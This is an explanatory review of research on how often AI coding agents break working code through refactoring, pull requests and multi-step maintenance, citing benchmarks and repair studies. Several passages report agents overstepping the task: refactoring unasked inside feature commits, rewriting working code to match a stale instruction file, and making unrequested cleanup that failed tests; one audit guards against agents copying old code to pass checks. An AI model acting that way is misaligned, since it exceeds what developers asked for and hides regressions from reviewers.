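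Gheyi and colleagues describe a bug in IntelliJ's Extract Method command, which moves selected code into a new method. The following code is adapted from their example:

```java
String[] guests = {};
boolean hasGuests = false;
if (hasGuests) {
    System.out.println(guests[0]);
} else {
    System.out.println("nobody");
}
```

The list `guests` is empty, so reading its first element `guests[0]` would crash, but the program never does so because `hasGuests` is false. It prints "nobody". With an option called "Fold parameters" switched on, IntelliJ moved the `if` statement into a new method and replaced it with a call of this form:

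```java
printFirst(hasGuests, guests[0]);
```

Java evaluates a call's arguments before it enters the method, so the new version reads `guests[0]` every time and crashes. The tool did not check whether the expression was safe to evaluate early. According to Gheyi and colleagues, even experienced IntelliJ developers did not understand the problem from the first bug report.

Bug reports cannot provide a regression rate, because nobody reports the refactorings that worked, but they do provide test cases for other checkers. When Gheyi and colleagues gave language models 226 faulty refactorings from such reports, GPT-5.4 correctly identified 93.8%. However, the programs averaged only 11 lines, and the set contained no correct refactorings, so the result does not show how often the model would flag a correct refactoring as faulty.

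### How often language models change behaviour

A language model has no fixed preconditions for rewriting code, so any guarantee that behaviour is preserved has to come from checking the result. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) asked six models to simplify or speed up small Python programs, and told them to return the program unchanged if they could not do so safely. They tested the results by differential fuzzing, which runs both versions on many automatically generated inputs. They used 1,000 inputs for whole programs and 2,000 for single functions, and counted any difference in output as a change in behaviour.

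The share of refactorings that changed behaviour ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral. Simplifying code was no safer than optimizing it. The rate was higher for whole programs (32%) than for the two sets of single functions (22% and 25%), so size and complexity probably raise it.

The programs' own tests caught most of these 933 errors but missed 202. These silent regressions make up 5.7% of the 3,538 refactorings in the analysis. Stronger test suites would have caught more, since these averaged between 3 and 21 tests per program. Fuzzing can miss differences too. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a finite run without a mismatch is weaker evidence than a mismatch, and that ruling out every difference would require a proof that the two programs are equivalent.

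In *From Human to Machine Refactoring* (2026), GPT-4 had a similar error rate on Python classes, with about 84% of its refactorings passing all unit tests in an average run. Over ten attempts per task, it succeeded every time on 80% of the tasks and never on 11%, so repeating the request helped little. Mehta found much the same for bug fixes.

These models are well behind those in use in late 2026, so their rates should not be applied to current agents. *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026) tested eight frontier models on much larger jobs, in which an agent must move a whole project to different underlying technology without changing its behaviour. An audit first checked that the agent had done the migration, since copying the old code would pass any behavioural test. Of the 340 runs that passed the audit, 58% satisfied at least 99% of a fixed set of behavioural checks, but only 26% satisfied all of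 them.

Six other agents then wrote new tests to look for hidden differences. Only 28 of the original 520 runs passed every stage, so the new tests must have rejected at least 60 of the roughly 88 runs with a perfect score on the fixed checks. Some of those tests may have enforced details that no user would care about. Even so, current agents evidently get most of a large migration right but leave a few differences, and a reviewer can easily approve such a result.

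### Refactoring hidden in other changes

Agents also refactor without being asked. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed 14,998 commits by coding agents in open-source Java projects and found 51,412 refactorings. Of these, 36.6% were in commits whose messages did not mention refactoring, which suggests that the agent restructured nearby code while fixing a bug or adding a feature.

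The true share of agents' refactoring done alongside other work is probably higher, because Horikawa and colleagues identified refactoring commits by a list of keywords that includes "fix", "add" and "change". A commit with the message "Add export button" would count as declared refactoring if it also renamed a variable. Earlier research estimated that humans do about 60% of their refactoring alongside other work. Horikawa and colleagues did not check whether the agents' refactorings were correct. One agent, OpenAI's Codex, made 89% of the commits. The most common operations were renaming variables and changing their types, both of which Di Penta and colleagues had linked to fewer later fixes than average.

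Mixing refactoring with a new feature makes errors harder to see because the reviewer has to check that the lines adding the feature change behaviour and that the restructured lines do not. A diff usually shows both as deleted and added lines, so moved code looks new, and a small alteration inside it is easy to miss. If an old test fails, the reviewer cannot tell from the failure alone whether the new feature was meant to change that result.

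Software can only partly separate refactoring from edits that change behaviour. *How Much Can a Behavior-Preserving Changeset Be Decomposed into Refactoring Operations?* (2025) found that a standard refactoring detector could account for at most 34% of the changes that preserved behaviour. Adding 67 more types of operation raised this to 77.5%.

In a human-written commit from October 2015, described by Ferreira and colleagues, a developer adding a feature to the Java framework Spring Boot also moved some startup code into a new method but did not pass the user's command-line arguments to it. Four months later, a user upgraded and found that the program no longer loaded its configuration file. The mistake would have been obvious in a commit that only moved code, because startup was not supposed to change. Horikawa and colleagues therefore advise developers to tell agents not to refactor beyond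 the task, and to require any cleanup to be in a separate commit or pull request.

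## How often coding agents break working code in a single change

Coding agents often open pull requests under their own names, so researchers can find many of these pull requests in public projects. Much of the research uses AIDev, a dataset of pull requests by five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the agents that wrote them were much weaker than those in use in late 2026.

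### Breaking changes by agents and humans

*Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses AIDev to compare how often agents and humans break the interfaces of Python code. It covers 4,798 pull requests from agents and 1,026 from humans, all labelled as features, bug fixes, performance improvements, refactorings or chores (miscellaneous upkeep). The comparison excludes tests, examples and other files outside the core code, which leaves 23,333 changed files from agents and 36,991 from humans. A file counts once for each commit that changed it.

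Existing tools for this job compare two full versions of a program, and the researchers wanted to work directly from diffs. They therefore wrote their own detector:

1. It rebuilds the code before and after each changed block of a diff.
2. It parses both versions into syntax trees, which represent code as nested classes, functions and arguments instead of as text.
3. It compares the trees using 17 patterns of breaking change, such as a removed function or a changed parameter.

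The detector flagged 3,538 files. Two of the researchers independently reviewed 94 of these and confirmed 95.7% and 93.6%, so false alarms are rare by the detector's own definition. They did not review a sample of the files it passed, so the number of breaking changes it missed is unknown.

| | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Changed files with a potential breaking change | 3.45% | 7.40% |
| Pull requests with at least one | 11.3% | 21.18% |
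| Changed files, by task: | | |
| Feature | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fix | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance improvement | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chore | 9.35% | 4.95% |

Overall, the agents' rate was about half the human rate. For refactorings and chores, the agents' rate was higher, which is why the paper calls them risky maintainers. Their rate was also higher for performance improvements, although Ferdous and colleagues group these with features and fixes. Among the agents, the rate per file ranged from 2.62% for Codex to 5.10% for Claude Code.

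Ferdous and colleagues also checked whether the rate varied with the agents' confidence scores, nearly all of which were 8, 9 or 10. It was 3.94% at a score of 8, 3.96% at 9 and 3.16% at 10, so the score is little help in deciding which changes to review. They do not explain where the scores came from. Agents do not normally rate their own pull requests, so the scores may instead be a language model's confidence in how it sorted the pull requests by task.

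### Different tasks and different sizes

The human pull requests in this comparison changed about 36 files each on average, while the agent ones changed about 5. Affected human pull requests had about 13 flagged files each, compared with 1.5 for affected agent ones, so a few very large human pull requests could account for much of the 7.40%. The rates per pull request are less sensitive to those few, but a pull request with seven times as many files has more chances to break something. We cannot tell from these data which group would do better on changes of equal size.

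Agents and humans also did different mixes of tasks. The overall human rate is so close to the human rate for features that at least 85% of the human files must have come from feature work. The reversal depends on the human rates for refactorings and chores, which come from the remaining 15% or less. People may also give agents the easier jobs within each category. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compared 31,268 agent pull requests with 6,135 human ones, found that the agents' were smaller, and named task selection as a possible cause. Matching agents and humans by project would have removed some of these differences, but Ferdous and colleagues did not do so.

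The detector compares interfaces, so a flagged file is only a potential regression, and regressions that leave the interface intact go undetected. For example, a pull request that removes a function may also update every caller. The detector also reads each changed block separately, so it may count a function that moved to another file as deleted. These false positives probably affect refactoring most, since much of refactoring is moving and renaming code. The filters did not exclude unmerged pull requests, so none of these figures is an escape rate.

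### Repairs after merging

A later repair is more direct evidence that a change was faulty. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed merged pull requests for 30 days. They counted a later bug-fix pull request as a candidate fix if it changed at least one of the same files, ignoring files such as changelogs that nearly every pull request touches. They then used a language model to check whether each candidate repaired a problem that the earlier change had introduced. A researcher reviewed a sample of the fixes accepted by the model and confirmed 90% of them.

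Of 4,505 merged agent pull requests, 22.9% had a candidate fix, meaning a later fix to the same file, but only 4.5% had a fix verified as related to the original change. Most of the later fixes therefore had nothing to do with that change, and counting them all will greatly overstate how often agents break working code.

For the period with data on both groups, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found verified fixes for 3.68% of agent pull requests and 2.34% of human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). Part of that gap may come from the search, which could only find fixes in the AIDev dataset, and AIDev includes only a sample of human pull requests. Humans wrote 89% of the fixes to human changes but only 27% of the fixes to agent changes, so any missing human pull requests would lower the human rate more.

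Two other studies found the opposite, but with weaker methods. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agent pull requests induced bugs less often than human ones. It used PyDriller's version of SZZ, which barely outperformed a trivial rule in the tests by Higo and colleagues. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, found that AI commits came just before human bug fixes less often than chance would predict. But the last commit to a file before a fix often did not cause the bug.

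Which agent writes a change may matter more than whether an agent or a human writes it. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) counted reverts, which are commits that undo an earlier change, in the 90 days after a merge. The rate was 6.1% for Codex, 11.5% for humans and 14.5% for Devin, and the other three agents were statistically indistinguishable from humans. These rates are probably too high, because the study counted commits with revert-like messages that touched the pull request's most-changed file, and some of those must have undone other people's work. The order of the agents may also reflect the tasks people use each one for.

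New files written by agents seem to need fewer bug fixes than those written by humans. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 508 files created by agents with 508 created by humans in the same 100 projects, using every later commit to them for at least six months. In the first month, the agents' files received about half as many commits as the humans' files. Over the whole period, bug fixes made up 11.7% of the commits to agents' files and 16.8% of those to humans' files, or about 0.36 and 0.56 fixes per file. New features were the most common change to agents' files (21.8%), which suggests to Sawada and colleagues that the first version often left out something users needed. Humans made 83% of the later changes to agents' files.

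A low number of repairs does not necessarily mean the code has few bugs. Sawada and colleagues point out that developers may avoid code they find hard to understand, or the program may hardly use some of these files. The study also left out Codex, whose commits do not identify it as the author. Because the study follows files that agents created, it provides little evidence about how often agents break existing code.

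### Defects that surface months later

Bugs often take longer than 30 days to find. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected pairs of real pull requests in which the second fixed a bug that the first had introduced, and the median time between the two was 88 days. The paper used these pairs to build Foresight-SWE, a benchmark that tests whether agents make the same mistakes as the original developers.

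They selected the pairs in four stages:

1. They looked for fixes whose description named the earlier change, for example as a bug "introduced in" it. For other fixes, which they found through changelogs, Django's issue tracker and security advisories, they used SZZ to identify the earlier change. This gave 11,609 candidate pairs from 35 projects.
2. Language models removed pairs in which the second pull request added a feature, undid an intentional change for reasons of policy, or had the wrong pull request named as its cause. Both pull requests also had to date from 2021 to 2026 and come with tests. This left 2,262 pairs.
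3. The researchers rebuilt each project as it stood before and after each pull request and ran the tests. The second pull request's tests had to fail immediately after the first change and pass after the repair. This left 815 pairs.
4. A language model wrote a description of the first change that did not reveal the defect. After further checks 492 pairs remained, and the benchmark uses 212 of them.

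In one pair, a contributor changed how the testing tool Pytest recognizes a virtual environment, a folder that holds a project's installed packages. The new code looked for Python's standard marker file. Environments made with the popular package manager conda lacked that file, so Pytest began collecting test files from installed packages as if they belonged to the user's project. Reports of widespread breakage had arrived by day 23, and a fix followed on day 25.

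Most of the repairs were small, with a median of 15 changed lines. In 129 of the 212 pairs, the later test fails because a result is wrong rather than because the program raises an error. The lack of an error helps explain how those defects survived review and release.

Each agent received the description of the first change and was graded on the tests from both pull requests. Across 11 models, agents completed the original task in 60.7% of cases on average, but they both completed it and avoided the later defect in only 14.8%. About three quarters of the solutions that passed the original task's tests therefore failed at least one test for the later defect. Claude Opus 5 had the highest combined rate, at 24.5%. Qwen3.8 Flash Next completed the most tasks (92.0%) but did both in only 20.8% of cases. Agents did worse on silent defects (12.5%) than on ones that raise an error (18.5%).

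All eleven models failed one task that needed a single extra line. A library lets users supply a function that adjusts the fields of a class, and the task was to run that function before checking the order of the fields. In simplified form, the obvious solution is:

```python
fields = adjust(fields)    # the user's function
check_order(fields)        # reads every field
build_class(fields)        # reads them again
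```

Users often write `adjust` as a generator, whose values can be read only once. `check_order` uses up the values, leaving none for `build_class`. Under the old order the values were read only once, so the change broke working code. The repair stores the values in a tuple, which can be read repeatedly.

Patel and colleagues then gave five of the models a description of the defect and asked them to repair it. The models succeeded in 91.2% of cases, compared with an average of 19.9% when they had to foresee the problem. The tasks differed somewhat, since the repair started from a later version of the project and had a single goal. Even so, the agents could evidently write the correct code once they knew what was wrong, and the hidden tests were mostly fair.

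### Asking agents to look for problems

Patel and colleagues tried two ways of making three of the models more careful. In one, they used a proactive prompt at the start to tell the agent to consider edge cases that the task did not mention. In the self-review condition, the agent finished its patch, ran the review command built into Claude Code or Codex, and fixed any problems it found.

| Model | Setting | Original task completed | Completed and later defect avoided |
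|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No extra instruction | 84.4% | 18.4% |
| | Proactive prompt | 82.5% | 31.6% |
| | Self-review | 69.8% | 24.1% |
| | Both | 70.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | No extra instruction | 77.8% | 24.5% |
| | Proactive prompt | 75.5% | 32.5% |
| | Self-review | 68.4% | 35.8% |
| | Both | 64.6% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No extra instruction | 59.9% | 17.0% |
| | Proactive prompt | 44.8% | 13.7% |
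| | Self-review | 57.1% | 18.4% |
| | Both | 42.5% | 14.2% |

The two stronger models avoided many more defects, but they also failed more of the original tasks. With self-review, GPT-5.6 Sol completed a net 31 fewer of the 212 tasks. For Claude Opus 5, self-review raised the share of completed solutions without the later defect from 32% to 52%, while the number of completed solutions fell from 165 to 145. The proactive prompt made Sonnet 5 worse on both measures. Patel and colleagues also report that popular code-review skills (ready-made instructions that users add to an agent) did not help agents avoid the defects.

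Extra care can cause a model to fail a task, as an example from the networking library aiohttp shows. The original developer had fixed a bug in which cancelled requests released a connection too early, but the fix did not properly separate releasing a connection from closing it. Without extra instructions, Opus 5 made the same mistake. With the proactive prompt, it kept the two operations separate but also made unrequested cleanup changes that caused the tests for the original task to fail.

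### Why Foresight-SWE does not give a regression rate

Every task in Foresight-SWE is one that a developer got wrong, so the original developers would score zero on the combined measure. Patel and colleagues did not measure how many other programmers would have made the same mistake. Foresight-SWE leaves out changes that developers got right, and the agents' error rate on those is probably far below three quarters. The benchmark cannot detect mistakes that only an agent would make, unless the existing tests catch them.

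Some of the defects are not regressions either. The selection process required the later tests to fail after the first pull request, but not to pass before it. If that pull request added a feature, as 88 of the 212 did, the untested case may never have worked.

The results do support the claim that agents and human programmers often overlook the same cases. Reviewers had already approved every one of these mistakes when a human made it, so a team that relies on human review to catch an agent's oversights may find that its reviewers miss them too.

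### What developers report

Developers report a wider range of faults than tests detect. In the survey *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 43.1% of respondents reported duplicated code, 35.8% version conflicts and 29.2% code that was not compatible across environments. One respondent's AI-generated configuration file listed the wrong versions of other packages, which delayed development until someone corrected it. Another team spent two days debugging an AI-generated module before rewriting it from scratch. Duplicated code breaks nothing at first, but it makes later regressions more likely because someone may change one copy and forget the other. The survey measured how many developers had encountered each problem, so its percentages cannot be converted into a rate per change.

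Some respondents blamed poor guidance about the project, and an experiment with two agents shows how that can cause regressions. Many projects keep instructions for agents in an `AGENTS.md` file, which can become outdated as the code changes. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), the file conflicted with the existing code, and Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs. The original tests then failed in 17 of those 20, or 21% of all runs. In one project, the instructions specified plain text constants, so the agent removed a class named `Column` that other code still imported. Claude Code never rewrote existing code, and Codex CLI stopped doing so after the researchers added a sentence that made agents follow the code. The 21% applies only to projects with misleading instructions, but it shows how much instructions can affect the regression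 rate.

The rate also depends on when it is measured. *Between the Commits* (2026), a study of one program written entirely by AI, found that 14.3% of the checked events in the program's development introduced an error. It reports that the program's tests, also written by the AI, caught these errors before the agent committed its code. One project is too few to generalize from, but it shows that an agent's error rate while it works can be much higher than the rate at which errors reach its committed code.

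### Failures in production

The best-known independent data on failures after release come from DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud. DORA defines the change fail rate as the share of deployments that need immediate intervention, such as a rollback or an urgent fix, and the rework rate as the share that are unplanned and result from an incident. Its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025. It found that greater use of AI was associated with faster delivery, a reversal from the year before, and with less stable delivery.

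The survey does not show how many AI-written changes failed. DORA reports effects in standard deviations, as its lead, Nathen Harvey, explained to TechTarget, and these cannot be converted into a number of failures. The data also do not show whether failures come from worse code or from faster delivery that overwhelms a team's checks. The sample calculator accompanying DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) assumes that the change fail rate rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI. DORA did not measure this increase, and users can replace the figures with their own (InfoQ, 2026).

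Companies that sell development tools publish more dramatic numbers, but these do not agree. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports a 242.7% rise in incidents per pull request. DX reports change failure rates rising or falling by three percentage points, against an industry benchmark of 4%. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) drew on more than 22 million automated runs at the testing company CircleCI and found that success rates on projects' main branches had recovered from a five-year low by August 2026. These figures deserve little weight because the companies measure different things among their own customers and each has a product to sell.

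### A plausible range

For ordinary features and bug fixes, the most useful starting point is the share of merged agent pull requests that needed a verified fix within 30 days, which is about 4% after correcting for the language model's mistakes. Some of those fixes completed unfinished work rather than repairing regressions. Half of the wrong patches that Wang and colleagues examined by hand were regressions, and the same proportion here would give a regression rate of about 2%. But 30 days is too short to find every defect. If defects generally surfaced as slowly as those in Foresight-SWE, the 30-day count would miss more than half of them, and the share needing a fix would exceed 8%. A reasonable estimate of the regression rate for the agents of 2025 is therefore roughly 2% to 10% of merged pull requests. This is an escape rate, and it excludes regressions that nobody has noticed.

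Refactoring and maintenance chores are probably riskier than bug fixes, though the evidence is thinner. Per file, agents made potentially breaking changes 2.5 times as often in refactorings as in bug fixes, and 3.5 times as often in chores. Dristi and Dwyer found silent regressions in 5.7% of small refactorings by older models, so it is plausible that 5% or more of refactorings in projects with few tests introduce regressions that nobody catches. Migrating a whole project is riskier still, since even the frontier agents in *SWE Refactor Bench* usually changed some behaviour.

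## What happens when agents build on their own earlier changes

The rates so far were calculated for each change separately. In long-running maintenance, an agent starts each task from code it changed earlier, so a mistake in one change can affect the next. SWE-bench cannot show this effect because every task starts from code the project's developers wrote.

An earlier change can make the next one harder in two ways. It can leave an inherited failure, a test that is already failing. For example, if the next agent adds a list of the best-rated products to the shop's website and the list calls the faulty `average_rating`, it will crash at the first product without ratings. The earlier change can also leave code that works but is harder to build on, which Pan and colleagues call code debt. An agent might copy the rating calculation into five pages, all of which show the right number. An agent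 that later has to exclude ratings from banned users must then find all five copies. Running the earlier tests and repairing what fails would remove inherited failures, but only better-designed code would reduce code debt.

### Twenty rounds on one project

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, had agents develop real Python projects from an earlier version towards a later one. The benchmark has 100 tasks from 68 projects. On average, 71 commits and 233 days of project history separate the two versions. Each task runs for up to 20 rounds:

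1. An outside system runs the later version's tests on the current code and records the failures.
2. An "architect" agent reads the failures and the code, then writes down one to five urgent requirements in ordinary language, without prescribing an implementation.
3. A "programmer" agent edits the code to meet those requirements. It may read the tests, but it may not change or run them.

The next round starts from the result. The main score compares the number of passing tests $n$ in the current code $c$ with the numbers in the starting version $c_0$ and the target version $c_*$:

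$$a(c) = \frac{n(c) - n(c_0)}{n(c_*) - n(c_0)}$$

(If the agents fall below the starting point, the divisor is $n(c_0)$ instead.) If the starting version passes 80 tests and the target passes 100, a round that fixes 10 tests and breaks 2 scores 0.4. A round that fixes 8 and breaks none gets the same score, so the measure can hide regressions.

Chen and colleagues also report a zero-regression rate, the share of tasks in which no passing test ever starts to fail. The rate was below 0.25 for most of the 20 models, and only two models, both versions of Claude Opus, exceeded 0.5.

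This measure is strict because one broken test in any round counts against the whole task, so even a modest error rate per round would produce a low score. Weaker models also tended to use all 20 rounds while stronger ones finished early, which gave the weaker models more chances to break something. The programmer was barred from running tests, so it could not catch a mistake before the round ended. The notes to Skylenage's published *SWE-CI* data add that a model may repair a regression in a later round. The zero-regression rate therefore measures how often agents complete a task without breaking anything along the way, and the final code may be in better shape than the rate suggests.

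### More frequent but smaller regressions

In later rounds, regressions became more frequent for 12 of the 20 models, and each regression affected a smaller part of the test suite for 11 of them. Chen and colleagues suggest that the agents meet the easy requirements first and then use trial and error on the hard ones, making many small edits that each risk causing a small regression.

Regressions probably get smaller partly because the architect is instructed to begin with the changes that will make the most tests pass, and to prefer shared low-level code over special cases. A mistake in shared code can break many tests at once, while one in a special case usually breaks few. Regressions may also become more frequent because easy tasks finish early and only the hard ones reach the later rounds.

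Neither trend is well established. If each model's regression rate were equally likely to rise or fall, at least 12 of 20 models would show a rise about a quarter of the time.

Each company's later models always scored higher overall on SWE-CI than its earlier ones, and models released in 2026 made the largest gains. But when *EvoWeb* (2026) gave 14 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, sequences of ten requests for the same web application, even the best models did not sustain high-quality functionality through the sequence. The requests always built on the agent's own application, so a poor result late in the sequence could come from earlier damage or from a harder request, a limitation SWE-CI shares.

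### The same task from two starting points

Pan and colleagues separated these explanations by running each task twice. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 sequences of three real changes. For the second and third changes, the agent starts once from the developers' version of the earlier work and once from its own. The request, model and hidden tests are identical, and each task runs in a fresh session, so only the code carries over. If $Y_A$ is 1 when the agent succeeds from its own code and 0 when it fails, and $Y_D$ is the same for the developers' code, the effect of the starting point is

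$$\Delta = \text{average of } (Y_A - Y_D)$$

The study covered five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, with two models each (GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash), for a total of 1,996 pairs. The agents completed about 46% of the tasks when starting from the developers' code and 40% when starting from their own, a loss of 5.6 percentage points (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2). All ten combinations of system and model showed a loss, and the average loss grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. On the first task, where both runs began from the same code, the difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction, so chance variation between runs is an unlikely explanation.

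The loss rises to 14.0 percentage points if success also requires every test from the earlier tasks to pass. By that standard, the agents succeeded in 33.6% of the tasks when they started from the developers' code and 19.6% when they started from their own.

The results from the developers' code also imply a regression rate. All earlier tests pass at the start of those runs, so the agent must have broken any that fail at the end. The agents completed about 46% of all tasks, but completed only 33.6% with the earlier tests still passing, so roughly a quarter of the completed tasks broke something from an earlier one. This is far above the 2% to 10% estimated earlier for merged pull requests. But nobody had reviewed these changes, the agents could not see the earlier tests, and nearly three quarters of the later tasks extended, modified or relied on behaviour from earlier ones.

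### What the agents inherited

In 68% of the pairs, the agent's own code already failed an earlier test when the new task began. Most of these inherited failures were probably unfinished work rather than regressions. The agents had completed only about 43% of the first tasks, so more than half of the second tasks started from code in which the first task was done wrongly or not at all. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task. In 38%, the code ran but gave wrong results, and in 26%, names or arguments were missing or did not match the tests.

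| Agent's own starting code | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's code | Difference | Difference on new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 | −5.6 |
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 | −1.4 |

In the third and fourth columns, success means completing the new task with all earlier tests passing. This definition partly explains the 1.9%, because an agent that inherits a failure cannot succeed unless it also repairs a fault nobody told it about. The last column measures only whether the agent completed the new task. Agents that inherited a failure were 7.6 points less likely to do so, and still 4.4 points less likely when the inherited code gave wrong results but had no missing names or mismatched arguments.

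### A defect copied into the next change

One example comes from unidiff, a Python library that reads diffs. The first task was to add a function that builds a `PatchSet`, the library's representation of a diff, from a string. The library expects each line to keep its line ending, as it would when read from a file. The developers therefore wrapped the string in `StringIO`, which makes it behave like an open file. Claude Code, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, used `splitlines()` instead, which removes the endings:

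```python
from io import StringIO

text = "first\nsecond\n"
list(StringIO(text))    # ['first\n', 'second\n']
text.splitlines()       # ['first', 'second']
```

The agent's new function failed its hidden tests. The second task was to let the `PatchSet` constructor accept strings directly. The same agent used `StringIO` and passed when it started from the developers' code. When it started from its own code, it read its earlier function, reused `splitlines()` in the constructor and failed, leaving the library with the same defect in two places.

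A developer who had seen the first test fail could have fixed it by changing one line. Pan and colleagues advise agents to run the tests from earlier tasks before declaring a new one finished, and to repair an inherited failure instead of building on it. Their experiment kept those tests hidden, so it did not measure how much this would help.

### When the earlier tests pass

The loss disappeared when the agent's code passed all earlier tests. Pan and colleagues also removed tasks that the agent's earlier changes had already solved and a few they could not check, leaving 619 pairs. In these, agents did 2.7 points better starting from their own code than from the developers' code (95% interval −0.5 to +6.1). They conclude that agent-written code is as good a starting point for another agent as the developers' code if it keeps earlier tests passing.

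The data don't fully support that conclusion. On the new task alone, the difference was −1.1 points, with an interval from −3.8 to +1.6, so a loss of about three points is still possible. The 619 pairs also come disproportionately from easier tasks, where the agents had already done well.

Code that passes its tests can still make a later task fail. In one case, an agent had to make parse_crontab, a library for reading schedules, work under Python 3, which no longer has the function `xrange`. The developers defined `xrange` as another name for `range` throughout the file, while the agent replaced it only in the function that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. The third task failed on the agent's version because later code from the project's history relied on the developers' definition of `xrange`. Mixing the agent's code with the developers' was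 part of the problem, since an agent that had written the later code itself would have had no reason to use the missing name.

Pan and colleagues compared six properties of the agents' earlier changes with those of the developers' versions, including common measures of code quality such as size, complexity and number of dependent parts. None reliably predicted when an agent would fail starting from its own code but succeed starting from the developers'. The clearest pattern was that agents did better when their earlier change had touched functions that the next task needed to modify. However, only 89 pairs had different outcomes, so this part of the study is exploratory.

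In SWE-CI, Chen and colleagues found that code from all 20 models scored worse than human code on a maintainability index, which combines measures such as the number of possible paths through the code. This result is less worrying than it sounds because there is little sign that such scores predict whether the next agent will succeed, though they may matter to people reading the code.

SWE-Maintain tests only two models on sequences of three tasks. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) ranks GPT-5.6 Luna below Sol and Terra, two other models in the same family. A stronger model would probably complete more first tasks and so leave fewer inherited failures. Longer sequences would give any failures more time to spread.

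### Agent code that passes its tests but causes later failures

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) reached a less reassuring result in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* Their method, CodeThread, turns a benchmark task into two steps. First, it deletes the bodies of the functions involved, keeping only their names and arguments, and an agent rewrites them from a description. The rewritten code must pass every test the original passed and must not already resolve the benchmark's issue. The agent then tries to resolve that issue twice, once starting from its own code and once from the original human code.

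The experiment covered four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5) on four benchmarks. In 12 of the 16 combinations, agents resolved fewer issues when they started from agent-written code than from human-written code. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. Pooled across all models' full results, the success rate was about 53% from human code and 48% from agent code. The average drop was about 8 points for refactoring tasks and 4 for bug fixes.

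Each combination ran only once, so chance explains some of these differences. In the 454 cases where the agent succeeded from only one starting point, that starting point was human code 292 times and agent code 162 times. Chance alone is unlikely to produce an imbalance that large, although the cases are not fully independent because the same tasks recur across models.

Measures of complexity and length in the first step did not explain the imbalance here either. The clearest signal in the rewritten code was whether the agent had changed how it checked inputs or handled errors. When the agent had, the odds that human code was the better starting point were 1.83 times as high (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92).

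The following hypothetical example shows how this kind of drift can escape the tests:

```python
# Original
def get_timeout(settings):
    return settings["timeout"]

# Rewritten
def get_timeout(settings):
    return settings.get("timeout")
```

Both versions return the timeout when the settings contain one. If it is missing, the original raises an error and the rewritten version returns `None`. Both versions will pass a test suite in which every example includes a timeout. Suppose the next task is to show users a clear message when a setting is missing. An agent might write code elsewhere that catches the error and shows the message. That works with the original function, but the rewritten one never raises the error, so the program continues without a timeout.

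Patel, Hou and colleagues used a language model to judge how often drift had caused a failure. In 262 of the 292 cases where only the run from human code succeeded, the agent's first step differed substantively from the human code. The difference survived the second step unchanged in 86% of those 262 cases, but the model attributed the failing test to it in only 54 (20.6%). If chance caused about as many of the 292 failures as there were cases where only the run from the agent's own code succeeded, 130 failures remain to be explained. Drift accounts for at most two fifths of these, and the cause of the rest is unknown.

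Some of the drift may come from the experiment, because a language model wrote the descriptions the agents used to rebuild the functions. One sample description, for a function in Astropy, requires an error when the inputs have incompatible dimensions, but its list of implementation steps doesn't include a check for this. An agent that follows a description like this may add a check that the human version lacks.

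### Whether the two studies conflict

The studies found different average effects. When inherited code passed all earlier tests, Pan and colleagues found no loss, while Patel, Hou and colleagues found a loss of about five points. Three differences in study design could explain the gap.

In CodeThread, the second task always concerns functions that the agent has just rewritten, so any flaw in them is likely to affect that task. In SWE-Maintain, only 61% of the developers' patches for later tasks changed a file that an earlier patch had changed, and more than a quarter of the later tasks did not depend on the earlier ones. Agents in CodeThread must also recreate established code, including special cases that users and other parts of the program may rely on but no test covers. The changes in SWE-Maintain were small, with a median of 17 lines in the developers' version, and left most of the established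 code unchanged. Finally, the models in CodeThread were older, and newer ones may preserve untested behaviour better.

The two studies disagree less about causes than they seem to. Drift in error handling changes what the program does, so it is closer to an inherited failure than to badly organised code. If the original behaviour was correct, the drift is a silent regression. SWE-Maintain would class that code as a starting point that passes all earlier tests, because it measures only tested behaviour. Both studies are therefore compatible with the view that agents hinder later agents mostly by leaving behind wrong behaviour, only some of which the tests detect.

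A team that uses agents on the same project for months should be able to avoid much of the loss that Pan and colleagues measured by running all the earlier tests after every change. This would not help with the loss in CodeThread, where the agent's code had already passed those tests. If a function has an older version, the team could run both versions on many generated inputs, including invalid ones, as Dristi and Dwyer did for refactorings. This comparison would have exposed the missing timeout before another agent built on it.

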